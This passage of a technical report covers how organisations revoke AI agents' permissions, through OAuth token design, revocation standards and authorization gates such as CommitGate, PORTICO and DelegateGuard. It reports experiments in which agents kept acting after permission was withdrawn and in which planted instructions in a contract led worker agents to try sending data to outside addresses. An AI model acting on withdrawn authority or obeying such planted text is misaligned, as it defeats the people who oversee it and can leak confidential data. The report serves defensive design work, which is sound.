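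The agents could hardly have avoided this, since the permission was withdrawn at the last moment. When the withdrawal was visible, the same four models correctly left the account alone in all 12 runs, but they received no credit. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so it counts a correct refusal as a failed task and an unauthorized change as a success.

τ-bench's original tasks did not include the added permission, so this is not a flaw in the original benchmark. But a developer who used such a score to choose or train an agent would favour one that kept acting after a revocation. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorization separately from task success. This would require a record of when each permission ended and when each action took effect, which comparing final databases does not provide.

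### Why a notice can come too late

An agent can obey a notice only if it receives the notice before it acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions in the notice version of the service test, the model sent the final write together with the preparation request. The notice came back with the result of the preparation, after Qwen had already sent the write. A clearer notice would not have changed those 12 runs, but making Qwen wait for the first result might have.

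Human approval can create a longer gap. LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, can pause when a model requests a sensitive action and wait for a person to approve it. The version Santos-Grueiro tested then ran the approved action without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside service. In 23 runs across the five models, something the approval depended on changed during this process, and all 28 writes waiting for approval went ahead without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so a message to the model could not have stopped the write.

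An agent can also make its own approval stale. In one of the LangChain tasks, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in a single message, both approved for version 7. The first change turned the ticket into version 8, so under the test's rules the approval for the second had lapsed, but LangChain carried it out in all five cases. A rule that an approval covers one exact version is strict. Many organisations would let a person approve both changes as a pair, but they would have to state that in the approval.

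Shortening the gap reduces the risk. In the messaging tasks, Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between a call that read something and the call that relied on it. Combining the two calls into one operation cut this to 0.07 seconds. That could be enough protection against accidental changes. If people withdraw a given approval once every hundred days on average, at times unrelated to the agent's work, a one-day wait will include a withdrawal about 1% of the time, and a 1.7-second wait about once in five million times.

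But the timing of a withdrawal often depends on what the agent is doing. People may revoke an approval because they have seen what the agent is about to do, as when Yue tried to stop her agent while it was deleting emails. An attacker can also choose when to make a change, as in the rewritten script. The chance of a withdrawal in the last few seconds is then much higher than average.

Some requests will always be in transit when a revocation arrives. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses a rule that the system must either settle the order of the request and the revocation before the action takes effect or check the permission again when it does. Notifying the agent does neither, though it can save the agent wasted work and prompt it to look for a permitted alternative. The last check has to happen outside the model, where the action takes effect.

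## Access tokens that outlive the grant behind them

An outside service that cannot see the record of grants usually relies on an access token, a credential it accepts as proof of permission. After the organisation revokes G1, the export agent still holds its token, and whether that token still works depends on how each service checks it.

Revocation takes effect in stages. The organisation decides to stop the agent, the issuer later records that decision, and each outside service stops accepting the token some time after that. An administrator who sees a token marked "revoked" usually knows only that the issuer has updated its record.

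### How a service checks a token

Under OAuth 2.0, the issuer gives the agent's software an access token. Arcade, a company that makes software for agents, says this token might last 15 minutes or an hour. The software often gets a refresh token too, which it can use to get a new access token from the issuer without making the user sign in again.

The issuer can refuse any renewal. But if it cancels only the access token, the agent's software can immediately use the refresh token to get another access token. Refresh tokens can also last a long time. OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether they expire, according to a draft from the IETF, the body that publishes the OAuth standards.

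Access tokens come in two main kinds. A self-contained token lists its permissions and expiry time and carries the issuer's signature. The service can check these itself, so it will normally accept the token until it expires, even if the grant has been revoked. The other kind refers to a record that the issuer keeps. The service has to ask the issuer about the token, which is called introspection, and if the grant has been revoked, the response shows that the token is no longer valid.

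A self-contained token can outlive its grant even if nobody revokes anything. G2 ends at midnight on 31 October. If the issuer gives the export agent a one-hour token at 23:50, the token works until 00:50 unless the issuer sets it to expire with the grant.

### One revocation at three services

Suppose the export agent reads customer records from a database host, sends them to a conversion service and stores the results with an archive company. At 8:40 the organisation decides to revoke G1. An administrator enters the revocation at 9:00, and the issuer then cancels G1, G2 and the tokens it has on record as issued under them. The agent makes 10 calls a second to each of the three services.

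| Service | How it checks the token | When it stops accepting it | Possible calls after 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database host | looks it up at every call | 9:00 | 0 |
| Conversion service | reads the expiry time, 9:01 | 9:01 | 600 |
| Archive | reads the expiry time, 9:45; a different issuer issued this token | 9:45, or later if the agent can renew it | 27,000 |

The conversion service accepts another 600 calls after the grant ends, because the token has 60 seconds left and the agent makes 10 calls a second. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) multiplies call rate by time in this way to argue that delays designed for people are too long for agents. A person making one request a second could make only 60 in the same minute.

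The figure of 600 assumes that the token has a full minute left. If tokens last 60 seconds and revocations come at random moments, about 30 seconds remain on average, which allows 300 calls. Ten sub-agents with their own tokens could make ten times as many. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the damage, because a single call might export the whole database.

In this example, the longest delay before the database host refuses the agent is the 20 minutes between the decision and its entry in the issuer's record, which no token design shortens. Although the host refuses to supply more records after 9:00, the agent can still send the records it has already read to the archive. As Parakhin points out, revoking a credential doesn't remove what an agent has learned with it.

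### What OAuth's revocation standard requires

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token. An issuer that follows the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens. The standard recommends but doesn't require that the issuer also be able to cancel access tokens.

The client, which is the software that holds the token, sends the request, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that client. The export agent's software could therefore use the request to give up its own token, but the organisation couldn't use it to take the token away. Lodderstedt and colleagues recognise that owners may withdraw grants and that issuers may cancel tokens on their own initiative, but their standard does not define how an owner would withdraw a grant.

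The issuer also largely decides which other tokens a cancellation affects. If it cancels a refresh token and supports cancelling access tokens, it should also cancel the access tokens based on the same authorization. If it doesn't support this, they keep working until they expire. When a client cancels an access token, the issuer may cancel the matching refresh token or leave it in place.

Some services may still accept a token after the issuer returns a successful response to a revocation request, because the standard allows for a delay before every server knows about the cancellation. The issuer also returns the same success code for a token that was never valid, so a faulty script could submit the wrong string, receive a success code and leave the real token working. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that revoking a self-contained token immediately may need extra communication between the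 issuer and the service, for which there was no standard in 2013.

### A revocation control with exceptions

Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a control that lets administrators cancel existing OAuth access and refresh tokens during a suspected security incident. Buildkite runs automated software builds, and the cancelled tokens include those used by its command-line tool and by AI agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol. The cancellation runs in the background, so here too access can continue after the administrator's confirmation.

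Buildkite lists what the control leaves alone:

- personal API access tokens
- agent tokens (Buildkite's "agents" are the programs that run builds, not AI agents)
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens
- access to other organisations
- any new authorization made after the administrator confirms

Some of these exceptions are sensible, since cancelling the agent tokens would presumably stop every build. But an AI agent using a personal API token could keep working. Someone with a stolen browser session might also be able to authorize a new connection, because the control doesn't affect the session or later authorizations. Few companies publish such a list, and an administrator who has one at least knows what else to cancel.

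### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025, an attacker used stolen refresh tokens from Drift, a Salesloft sales platform that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attacker reached the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations, according to an article in The Hacker News contributed by Material Security, which sells a product for monitoring such connections.

The customers had approved Drift's access and the stolen tokens were valid, so the attacker didn't need to log in and extra login checks made no difference. No AI agent misjudged its permissions here, but the theft shows that when one company holds long-lived tokens for hundreds of others, stealing them can give an attacker access to all of those companies' accounts.

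The attacker also searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Cancelling Drift's tokens would not cancel those credentials, so each affected customer had to find the ones in its data and replace them.

### When agents exchange tokens

An agent can pass on part of its access through token exchange. The manager agent presents its own token to the issuer and receives a narrower one for the export agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which defines this procedure, says that the exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". Some issuers may revoke one token when the other is revoked, but the standard does not require this.

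If the issuer cancels the manager agent's token, the issuer must refuse any later attempt to exchange it. But the export agent's token, issued before the cancellation, may remain valid. Even if that token records the delegation chain, the record does not show whether the manager agent's token is still valid.

An exchange can even produce a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say this will typically not happen, but they allow it when the client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, for instance because the user has gone offline. That makes sense for an export that runs overnight. But revocation also invalidates the original credential, so the issuer has to distinguish a user who has gone offline from an organisation that has withdrawn its permission.

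Dantuluri and Sundi therefore rate token exchange as having no way to spread a revocation. They built an authorization broker of about 160 lines that keeps the missing link, and in their test it refused a token derived from a revoked one. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal, not an agreed standard, would also add "real-time cascading revocation" to token exchange.

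HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets and issuing credentials, already works this way. Each ordinary Vault token is the child of the token that created it. When a parent token is revoked, Vault also revokes all its descendants and any temporary credentials issued under any of these tokens, such as database logins. An administrator can create an "orphan" token for a job that must outlast the parent token, but the orphan must then be revoked separately.

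Vault can do this because it issues the tokens itself and keeps a record of them. It can also delete a database login it created, if it can reach the database. It has no such control over a self-contained token from another issuer, like the one at the archive.

Some newer token formats let a holder narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This suits agents that create many sub-agents quickly, but the issuer may have no record of the narrower copies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation in these systems as "largely unsolved", because there is no clear and immediate way for a user's revocation to reach tokens further down the chain.

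### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the Model Context Protocol's development kits at over 400 million when the current version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026. A gap in the protocol's rules could therefore affect many agents.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A tool server that supports it over the web should follow an OAuth-based procedure, must accept only tokens issued specifically for that server, and must reject invalid or expired ones. A server that communicates through a program's standard input and output, typically on the user's own computer, should take its credentials from the environment. Such a credential may be an ordinary API key, and revoking it then depends entirely on the service that issued it.

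The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as an application on a user's computer, the issuer must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. The document has no rule on how a tool server should learn that an issuer has revoked a token before it expires. Dantuluri and Sundi seem to have found this hard to classify, since they mark the protocol's support for revocation as partial in one table and absent in another.

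A tool server often has to call another service. The protocol forbids the server to pass on the token it received from the agent's software, so it needs a separate one. Stack Overflow (2026) recommends token exchange for this when the other service expects OAuth tokens. Separate tokens prevent one service from using a token meant for another. However, if an administrator cancels the agent's access to the tool server, the second token may remain valid. The agent can't use that token directly, but a job the tool server has already started could still use it to finish.

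### Shorter lifetimes or more lookups

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to issue tokens that expire sooner. This requires no changes to outside services, but agents have to renew more often. If 1,000 agents use one-hour tokens, the issuer handles about one renewal every four seconds. With one-minute tokens, it handles about 17 a second. With those shorter tokens, all 1,000 agents also lose access if the issuer is unavailable for longer than a minute.

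If a service uses introspection to check the token with its issuer at every call, a revocation takes effect almost as soon as the issuer updates its record, but the issuer has to handle far more requests. If 1,000 agents each make 10 calls a second, the issuer has to answer 10,000 lookups a second, and every call waits for an answer. When the issuer is unreachable, the service must either refuse legitimate work or accept tokens it can't check.

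A service can reduce the load by reusing each answer for, say, 30 seconds. An agent making 10 calls a second then causes one lookup instead of 300, but it could make up to 300 calls after a revocation. A lookup at every call is probably justified for exporting customer data, but is hardly necessary for reading public weather reports.

### Sending revocations to services

The issuer can notify services when it revokes something, instead of waiting for them to look up tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how organisations send each other security events. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines particular events, such as the end of a user's session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes the result as "near-real-time". If the conversion service received a notice two seconds after 9:00 and acted on it immediately,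 the agent could make 20 more calls there instead of 600.

Shared Signals is meant to be a standard way to notify connected organisations of a revocation, so Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* overstates the problem when it claims they have "no standard mechanism" for receiving that news. But both organisations have to implement Shared Signals and set up the connection between them, and the receiving service then has to match the event to the right tokens. An archive company that has never set up a connection with the organisation's issuer will not be notified of the revocation.

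Revocation notices can also fail without anyone realising. A service can detect a failed lookup, but if it misses a notice, it keeps accepting the token. Issuers that send notices therefore still need to make their tokens expire reasonably soon.

The notice can go to the agent's side instead. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design in which secure hardware holds an agent's cryptographic keys and each access token works only with the matching key. When the identity provider revokes the agent's access, a Shared Signals notice causes the authenticator to destroy the keys. The remaining tokens should then be useless, even at a service that never received the notice. The authenticator must still receive it, so an agent whose machine can reach the service but not the identity provider could continue until its token expires.

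### Limiting the number of operations

An issuer can also limit how many operations a credential permits before the agent must renew it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests this because an agent can do a great deal even within a short time limit. With a limit of 50, an agent whose grant has been revoked can complete at most 50 more operations under that credential, however fast it works.

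Parakhin compared this limit with three alternatives in a simulation that divides time into steps called ticks. In one scenario, a sales agent performs 100 operations per tick. In another, a bank revokes access along a chain of payment agents. In the last, software revokes agents' access when it detects that they are behaving abnormally. The table shows the average number of unauthorized operations.

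| Method | Sales agent | Bank payments | Abnormal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token expires after a fixed time | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Agent checks periodically | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Issuer sends revocations | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Limited number of operations | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales results mostly follow from the settings. The token lasted 60 ticks and the revocation came at the very start, so the agent had time for 60 times 100 operations. The simulation does little here except carry out the same multiplication as the formula, yet Parakhin treats the exact match between them as confirmation.

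The results in the other scenarios also depend on their settings. In the bank scenario, the revocation came at tick 100 and the tokens expired at tick 120, so ordinary expiry did slightly better than the operation limit. In the scenario with abnormal behaviour, tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ended after 300, so no token expired. The ranking of the methods is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank in real systems.

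The bank scenario does show a weakness of the operation limit, since a slow agent may take a long time to use up its allowance. An agent that acts once an hour could keep a 50-operation credential for two days. Combining the limit with an expiry time would prevent this.

A limit of 50 requires a renewal for 2% of operations, and a limit of 10 raises this to 10%. Somebody also has to keep the count where the agent can't reset it. If three services each count to 50 for the same token, the agent can perform 150 operations. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations for whatever does the most harm. For an agent that can export the whole database in one call, the only useful limit is one that requires a new check before every export.

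### Credentials that need a heartbeat

All these methods depend on the issuer at some point, whether to renew a token, look one up or send a notice. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a method in which an agent's credential stops working when its parent agent does. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens. If the assistant begins to write insecure code and its operator shuts it down, the sub-agents can continue to change and deploy software until their tokens expire.

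In Deochake's design, the parent regularly signs a message, called a heartbeat, that identifies the current time period. To use a service, a sub-agent must provide its own signature and a recent heartbeat. The service checks both using its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer. After the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old, so nobody has to reach the sub-agents or the service with a revocation notice.

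Deochake calculates that a sub-agent with a heartbeat every 10 seconds can keep working for at most 40 seconds after its grant ends, long enough for 400 calls at 10 a second. He reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0 by comparing those 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Compared with a token that lasts 60 seconds, the improvement is only 1.5-fold. He also lists a delay of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth introspection, but a service that checks every token with a working issuer would refuse the next call. Heartbeats have a clearer advantage when the service can't reach the issuer.

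Deochake tested the design with agents running GPT-4o-mini and reports that the checks added 0.71% to tool-call time. A revocation reached all 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy within the calculated time. Even when planted instructions had got past their other safeguards, agents made no tool calls after revocation, as one would expect from a check that does not depend on the model.

A network fault can also stop heartbeats, and because the service can't distinguish this from a revocation, legitimate sub-agents lose access. Deochake reduces such errors by delivering heartbeats through several routes and allowing a grace period, but a longer grace period also lets a revoked agent keep its access for longer. If an attacker steals the parent's heartbeat key, they can keep producing valid heartbeats until someone updates the services over the network, so Deochake keeps that key in secure hardware.

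The design works better for shutting down a whole agent than for revoking one grant. In Deochake's algorithm, a heartbeat contains the parent's key and the time period, but nothing about any particular permission. If the organisation revokes G1 but keeps the manager agent running for other work, the heartbeats continue and the export agent's credential stays valid. To stop the exports, the organisation would need a separate heartbeat for each grant, or a service that also checks whether G1 is still in force.

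## Checking permission outside the model

An authorization gate is a check outside the model that refuses any action the trusted record does not permit. It runs after the model requests a tool and before the operation starts. When the export agent tries to export customer data, the gate reads the ledger, finds that the organisation has revoked G1 and that G2 depended on it, and refuses the request. A check that only logs the problem or warns the agent is advisory, because the export still goes ahead.

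A gate can block forbidden actions, but it doesn't make the agent decide correctly. The agent can still attempt a forbidden action or hold back from a permitted one. The gate stops only the forbidden attempt, since an agent that holds back sends no request to check. Choi and colleagues express this with three binary values: *A* is 1 if the agent attempts the action, *y* is 1 if the record permits it, and *E* is 1 if the action takes place.

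```
advisory check:   E = A
gate:             E = A × y
```

If the agent doesn't attempt the action, *E* is 0 in both cases, even when *y* is 1.

### Eight attempts with and without a gate

Choi and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 on 64 pairs of histories like the ones with and without G3, so the correct answers within each pair were opposite. The model went through all 128 histories once with an advisory check and once with a gate. It made eight unauthorized attempts each time. All eight took effect under the advisory check and none under the gate. The model never answered both histories in a pair correctly, with or without the gate.

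The model made eight attempts in the 64 histories where the action was forbidden, but it got no pair right. If it made at most one attempt per history, it must have held back from a permitted action in at least 56 pairs. The gate could not correct those errors, and counting only unauthorized actions would make the model look much better than it was.

The experiment used one model, and the two sets of eight attempts came from separate runs, so the requests may have differed between them. No forbidden action got past the gate, but this follows from the gate's rule, so the test mainly confirms that the code applied the rule.

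In another test, better information corrected nearly all the decisions. Four open models working from a short extract of the history each got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When the researchers also gave them the ledger's answer to the current question, they each got 15 or 16 right. With a placebo answer, computed from the request without looking at the ledger, they got none right. An organisation that wants permitted exports to go through therefore has to give the agent access to the ledger as well as install a gate.

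### Checking and acting in one operation

If a gate checks the ledger and then starts the action, a revocation can still arrive between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro designed CommitGate to remove this gap by making the last check part of the change itself. Databases do something similar when they lock a record, check it and update it before anyone else can alter it.

The rule behind CommitGate is that at least one complete, current justification must cover the exact action at the moment it takes effect. For an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42, a justification can have five parts:

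- a grant that is still in force and names this exact change
- the facts the grant relied on, such as the ticket being at version 7
- any step that has to finish first, such as a second reviewer's approval
- a match between the change in the request and the change in the grant
- a route that is still open, for example because nobody has cancelled the agent's branch of work

Every policy must require the grant and the match, but whether it requires the other three facts depends on the action. Different services usually hold these facts. An approval service has a record of the grant, the ticket service has the version, and the software that coordinates the agents tracks which branches are active. Each service signs a statement about the facts it holds and adds an identifier for the justification the statement belongs to. The agent can pass the identifiers along, but it can't write or alter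 the statements.

When a request arrives, CommitGate checks the available justifications in order. For each one, it confirms that every required part is present, verifies the signatures, looks up the current state and compares the request with the approved action. It selects the first justification that passes. If none passes, it refuses the request and reports whether evidence was missing or out of date.

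The ticket service then locks the ticket, repeats the check and makes the change before releasing the lock. If someone revokes the approval after CommitGate's first check, the second check blocks the change unless it finds another grant that covers it. Similarly, an export agent that has lost G2 could continue under G3.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small systems, with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions for each kind of protection. Without any check, all 12 unauthorized actions went through. Rechecking the resource just before acting still let nine through. None went through when CommitGate was combined with a locked final check, or when a service performed the whole check itself under its own lock. Every arrangement allowed all 12 authorized actions.

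The safety therefore comes from the check inside the operation, which a service can provide without CommitGate. CommitGate adds shared code for services with different rules and a clearer reason for each refusal. It also worked with LangChain, the agent toolkit that otherwise runs approved actions without rechecking them. Of the 131 writes that five models attempted there, the protected version applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

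### Two valid claims and an approval nobody gave

Identifiers are necessary because a check can combine parts of different approvals. Suppose a ticket is at version 7 when its owner gives approval 3 for a status change. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8 but later revokes it, while approval 3 remains unrevoked.

| | In force? | Given for version 8? |
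|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no |
| Approval 4 | no | yes |
| Parts taken from both | yes, from approval 3 | yes, from approval 4 |

A program that checks conditions one by one might look for an approval for this change that is in force, and find approval 3. It might then look for a statement that names the current version, and find the one issued with approval 4. Both are genuine and up to date, so the program allows the change, even though the owner has revoked their only approval for version 8.

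CommitGate refuses the change because the two statements have different identifiers. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier comparison from the LangChain version, the change went through. The error appeared only in cases built to produce it, so it is unknown how often it occurs in real products.

A poorly designed ledger check could make the same mistake with the export. Nobody has revoked G2 itself, and the organisation may have a live grant to some other agent. A program that searches separately for a live grant from the organisation and a live grant to the export agent would then find both, even though no chain connects them.

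Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify an abstract model of the design. In that model, every accepted change has one complete justification. If the policy also requires the version, the grant must be in force and must have been given for the ticket's current version. The proof assumes that the services sign honest statements, never reuse an identifier, and apply every protected change through the locked check.

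### Reservations between services

The ticket service can lock its own records, but not those of a separate approval service. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, querying both services again just before the change caught approvals that the owner had already replaced, but missed those that the owner revoked after that check.

In CommitGate, the approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation, which is a signed permission for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The reservation has an expiry time and a number that works only once. The ticket service verifies the reservation, records the number as used and makes the change in a single operation.

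If the owner revokes the approval after the approval service has issued the reservation, the ticket service will accept the reservation until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proves that if a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the ticket service can accept the reservation no later than τ + 2ε seconds after it was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to within one second, the limit is 12 seconds.

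An access token can also outlive its grant, but it usually covers many actions, whereas a reservation covers only one. This limit greatly reduces the possible harm when each action is a ticket edit, but does little if an agent can export the whole database in one action. For revocation to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to be able to cancel reservations, or the two services would need a way to complete the operation together. In the tests with separate services, Santos-Grueiro always revoked the approval before the reservation existed, and tested revocation during a reservation's life only in simulated time.

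Shortening the reservation reduces the risk but can stop legitimate changes, so the time limit has to be long enough for the slowest legitimate client. With 16 workers editing different tickets across two cloud machines, about 97% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within 300 milliseconds. In an earlier setup, where the workers shared one client program, almost none met the 100-millisecond limit because the client took a median of 342 milliseconds.

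Compared with a simpler program that performed an equivalent check, CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore measure the time added by CommitGate's shared design. The increase would be larger for a service that now checks nothing.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

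An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes, and people can easily forget to withdraw it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions when the subtask that justified them ends.

In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `api.py` into `serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second, PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began and issues temporary handles, which are references that work only for particular files and kinds of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of options and refuses any later attempt to use them. The agent can't extend its access by writing that it is still working, because PORTICO relies on tests that it ran itself, signals from the software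 managing the workflow, or the decision of an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents completed all 10 tasks with each version. When they tried to reread a file after the subtask had ended, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs, while the other version allowed it every time. In six scripted cases that tested a forbidden write, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version allowed them.

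The design should produce those refusals, since a handle that the monitor has deleted cannot work. The equal task results are more informative, because they show that withdrawal need not reduce task completion. In a supplementary set of tests on real software projects, however, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 without withdrawal. Some permissions ended too early, some tasks had no approved way to renew them, and some agents didn't ask again.

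Removing withdrawn options from the agent's view might also prevent pointless requests, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests, compared with 84 when the agent could still see a wide range of options under the same rules. In another set, PORTICO blocked more, 48 compared with 39.

### Grants that can only narrow

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) deals with permissions that pass from one agent to another. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a worker agent. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive terms to an outside address.

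Each grant in DelegateGuard names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. A delegated grant can omit permissions from its parent grant but can't add any, and it must allow fewer further levels of delegation. The worker's grant permits it to send the formatted summary only to the user. If the planted sentence leads the worker to try the outside address, DelegateGuard blocks the attempt.

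Revoking a grant also revokes every grant beneath it, which matters when a worker starts a queued job after the agent that queued it has lost permission. In five tests of this kind, a fixed list of allowed destinations let every worker proceed because the destinations were still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused all five. In the export example, revoking G1 in DelegateGuard would also end G2 but leave a separate grant such as G3 in force. The prototype has no expiry dates, so it would not end G2 automatically on 31 October.

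Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Suppose such a monitor lets a code-review agent post comments in a public repository. The agent prepares a harmless comment and another that reveals an unpublished security flaw. Both comments have the same holder, purpose, declared data, operation, destination and chain of grants. Because the monitor permits the harmless comment, it must also permit the other, and anyone who reads the repository can learn about the flaw.

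The DelegateGuard experiments reached this limit. Confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in nine with it, all nine through public code-review comments. In a separate set of scripted workflows, a monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but only 20% of ordinary tasks finished, because most of them had to send confidential data to someone entitled to it.

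A revocation achieves less if the gate ignores content. The export agent may still hold customer records that it read before G1 ended. If another grant lets it post progress reports on a public page, the gate can't keep those records out of the reports.

### The argument for a record outside the model

After a revocation, the right decision can depend on a past grant that did not change anyone's access at the time, as with G3. Whatever makes the decision must have a record of that grant or be able to look it up.

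The text an agent works from is an unreliable place to keep the record of permissions. Compaction can drop a prohibition, memory can lose the label that marked a claim as unverified, and a revocation can arrive after the agent last checked. These are weaknesses of current systems, and a careful summary could preserve a small number of grants. But Choi and colleagues found that models had trouble maintaining the record even when that was their only task.

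In that test, Qwen and Gemma each updated a ledger after every eight events. The ledger was limited to 1,024 tokens, which was always enough for an accurate one. When given accurate ledgers, Qwen got 94 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 88. When using ledgers they had written themselves, Qwen got 57 and Gemma got 61. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instructions called the supplied ledgers complete and warned that the models' own might not be. Gemma's ledgers also failed in all 32 pairs where revoking one grant should have ended another, because they were missing dependencies. For example, a delegated grant's parent was no longer listed.

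An agent may not look up the right answer even when it can. When Choi and colleagues turned on Qwen's extended reasoning and offered it a tool that returned the ledger's decision, it used the tool in 24 of 64 cases and was right in all 24. In the other 40, it answered from its summary. With extended reasoning off and the tool available, it got every pair right. An attacker can also mislead an agent with planted text. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, one small model proposed what the text called for in 42 of 45 cases, and another did so in 44.

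Ordinary code between the model and the tool avoids these weaknesses. It can check the ledger at every request without having to fit it into a context window, and planted text can't make it skip the check. This is a good reason to require a check against an outside record, but not to hide the record from the agent, which can do more useful work if it knows what it may do.

### What the gate has to know and control

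A gate outside the model still needs the history of grants. If it reads only a list of current permissions, it cannot determine whether G3 exists any better than an agent can. Choi and colleagues make this point about their own gate. The ledger takes little storage, especially if each principal may have only one grantor for a right, but keeping it complete is harder. The gate will refuse legitimate work if a department grants access by email and nobody records it, and it will permit work that should have stopped if nobody records a revocation.

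A gate also controls only the requests that pass through it. If the export agent can run shell commands and has a copy of the archive token, it can contact the archive directly. Surapani and colleagues base their approach on complete mediation, an old security principle that requires a check at every access. For agents, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend network rules that prevent workers from opening their own connections. PORTICO blocks shell commands that it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them. The gate can also hold the tokens itself, so that a request that bypasses it has no credential.

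A gate can apply a policy correctly and still allow the wrong action if the policy is too loose, as happened in two sets of tests. In Santos-Grueiro's, when a grant identified only an approval number, protected services could carry out a different action under the same approval. A 30-line change that named the whole action in the grant blocked all six examples. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the original grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

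A policy can also allow actions that are acceptable individually but not in combination. For example, an agent that may export 100 records at a time can copy a large database through repeated exports. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A written policy is easier for people to check and correct than a model's behavior, but someone has to be responsible for reviewing it.

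### Legitimate work that a gate stops

A strict gate will sometimes refuse an action that the owner would have allowed. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval covered one version of a whole ticket, so editing an unrelated field cancelled the approval. This caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other four models. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 needed new approvals. Narrower conditions can reduce these refusals. In a separate test, a service-wide counter refused nine harmless changes, while conditions limited to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine.

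Some agents recover well from a refusal. In 42 protected runs where a permitted way forward existed, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's result includes 13 runs that its provider refused to answer. In the coding test, after a gate blocked publication to production, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the separately approved trial version, which their instructions had named as an alternative, in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A refusal therefore disrupts the work less when the agent knows why it happened and which permitted options remain.

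How much interruption is acceptable depends on the action. A delayed export is usually easier to fix than a leaked customer database. For a backup or an emergency alert, refusing may do more harm than allowing the action, so the organisation should arrange a second approved route in advance.

### Stronger models

Future models may decide well enough that no gate is needed, and results from Choi and colleagues provide some support for this. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right, and both mistakes were refusals of permitted requests. With a 256-token extract, it got none right, because the extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical. A stronger model could do better with the full history, but it could not recover a difference that the extract had removed, or know about a revocation that nobody had reported.

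More capable models may also fail to check whether their permission still holds. In Santos-Grueiro's service tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 of the 14 cases where it could have used its tools to discover an unannounced change.

Better judgment by the model would still be useful in cases the gate's rules don't cover. A model might detect that a permitted public comment contains a secret, or that a series of small exports adds up to the whole database. It can flag such problems before the gate checks the action, and the gate can still refuse an action that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

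### Revoking the export grant

At 8:40 on 9 October, the organisation decides to revoke G1, and an administrator prepares to enter the revocation at 9:00. An export is waiting in a queue, and the export agent uses the same database host, conversion service and archive as in the earlier token example. The procedure below combines methods from several sources, none of which tested the whole sequence.

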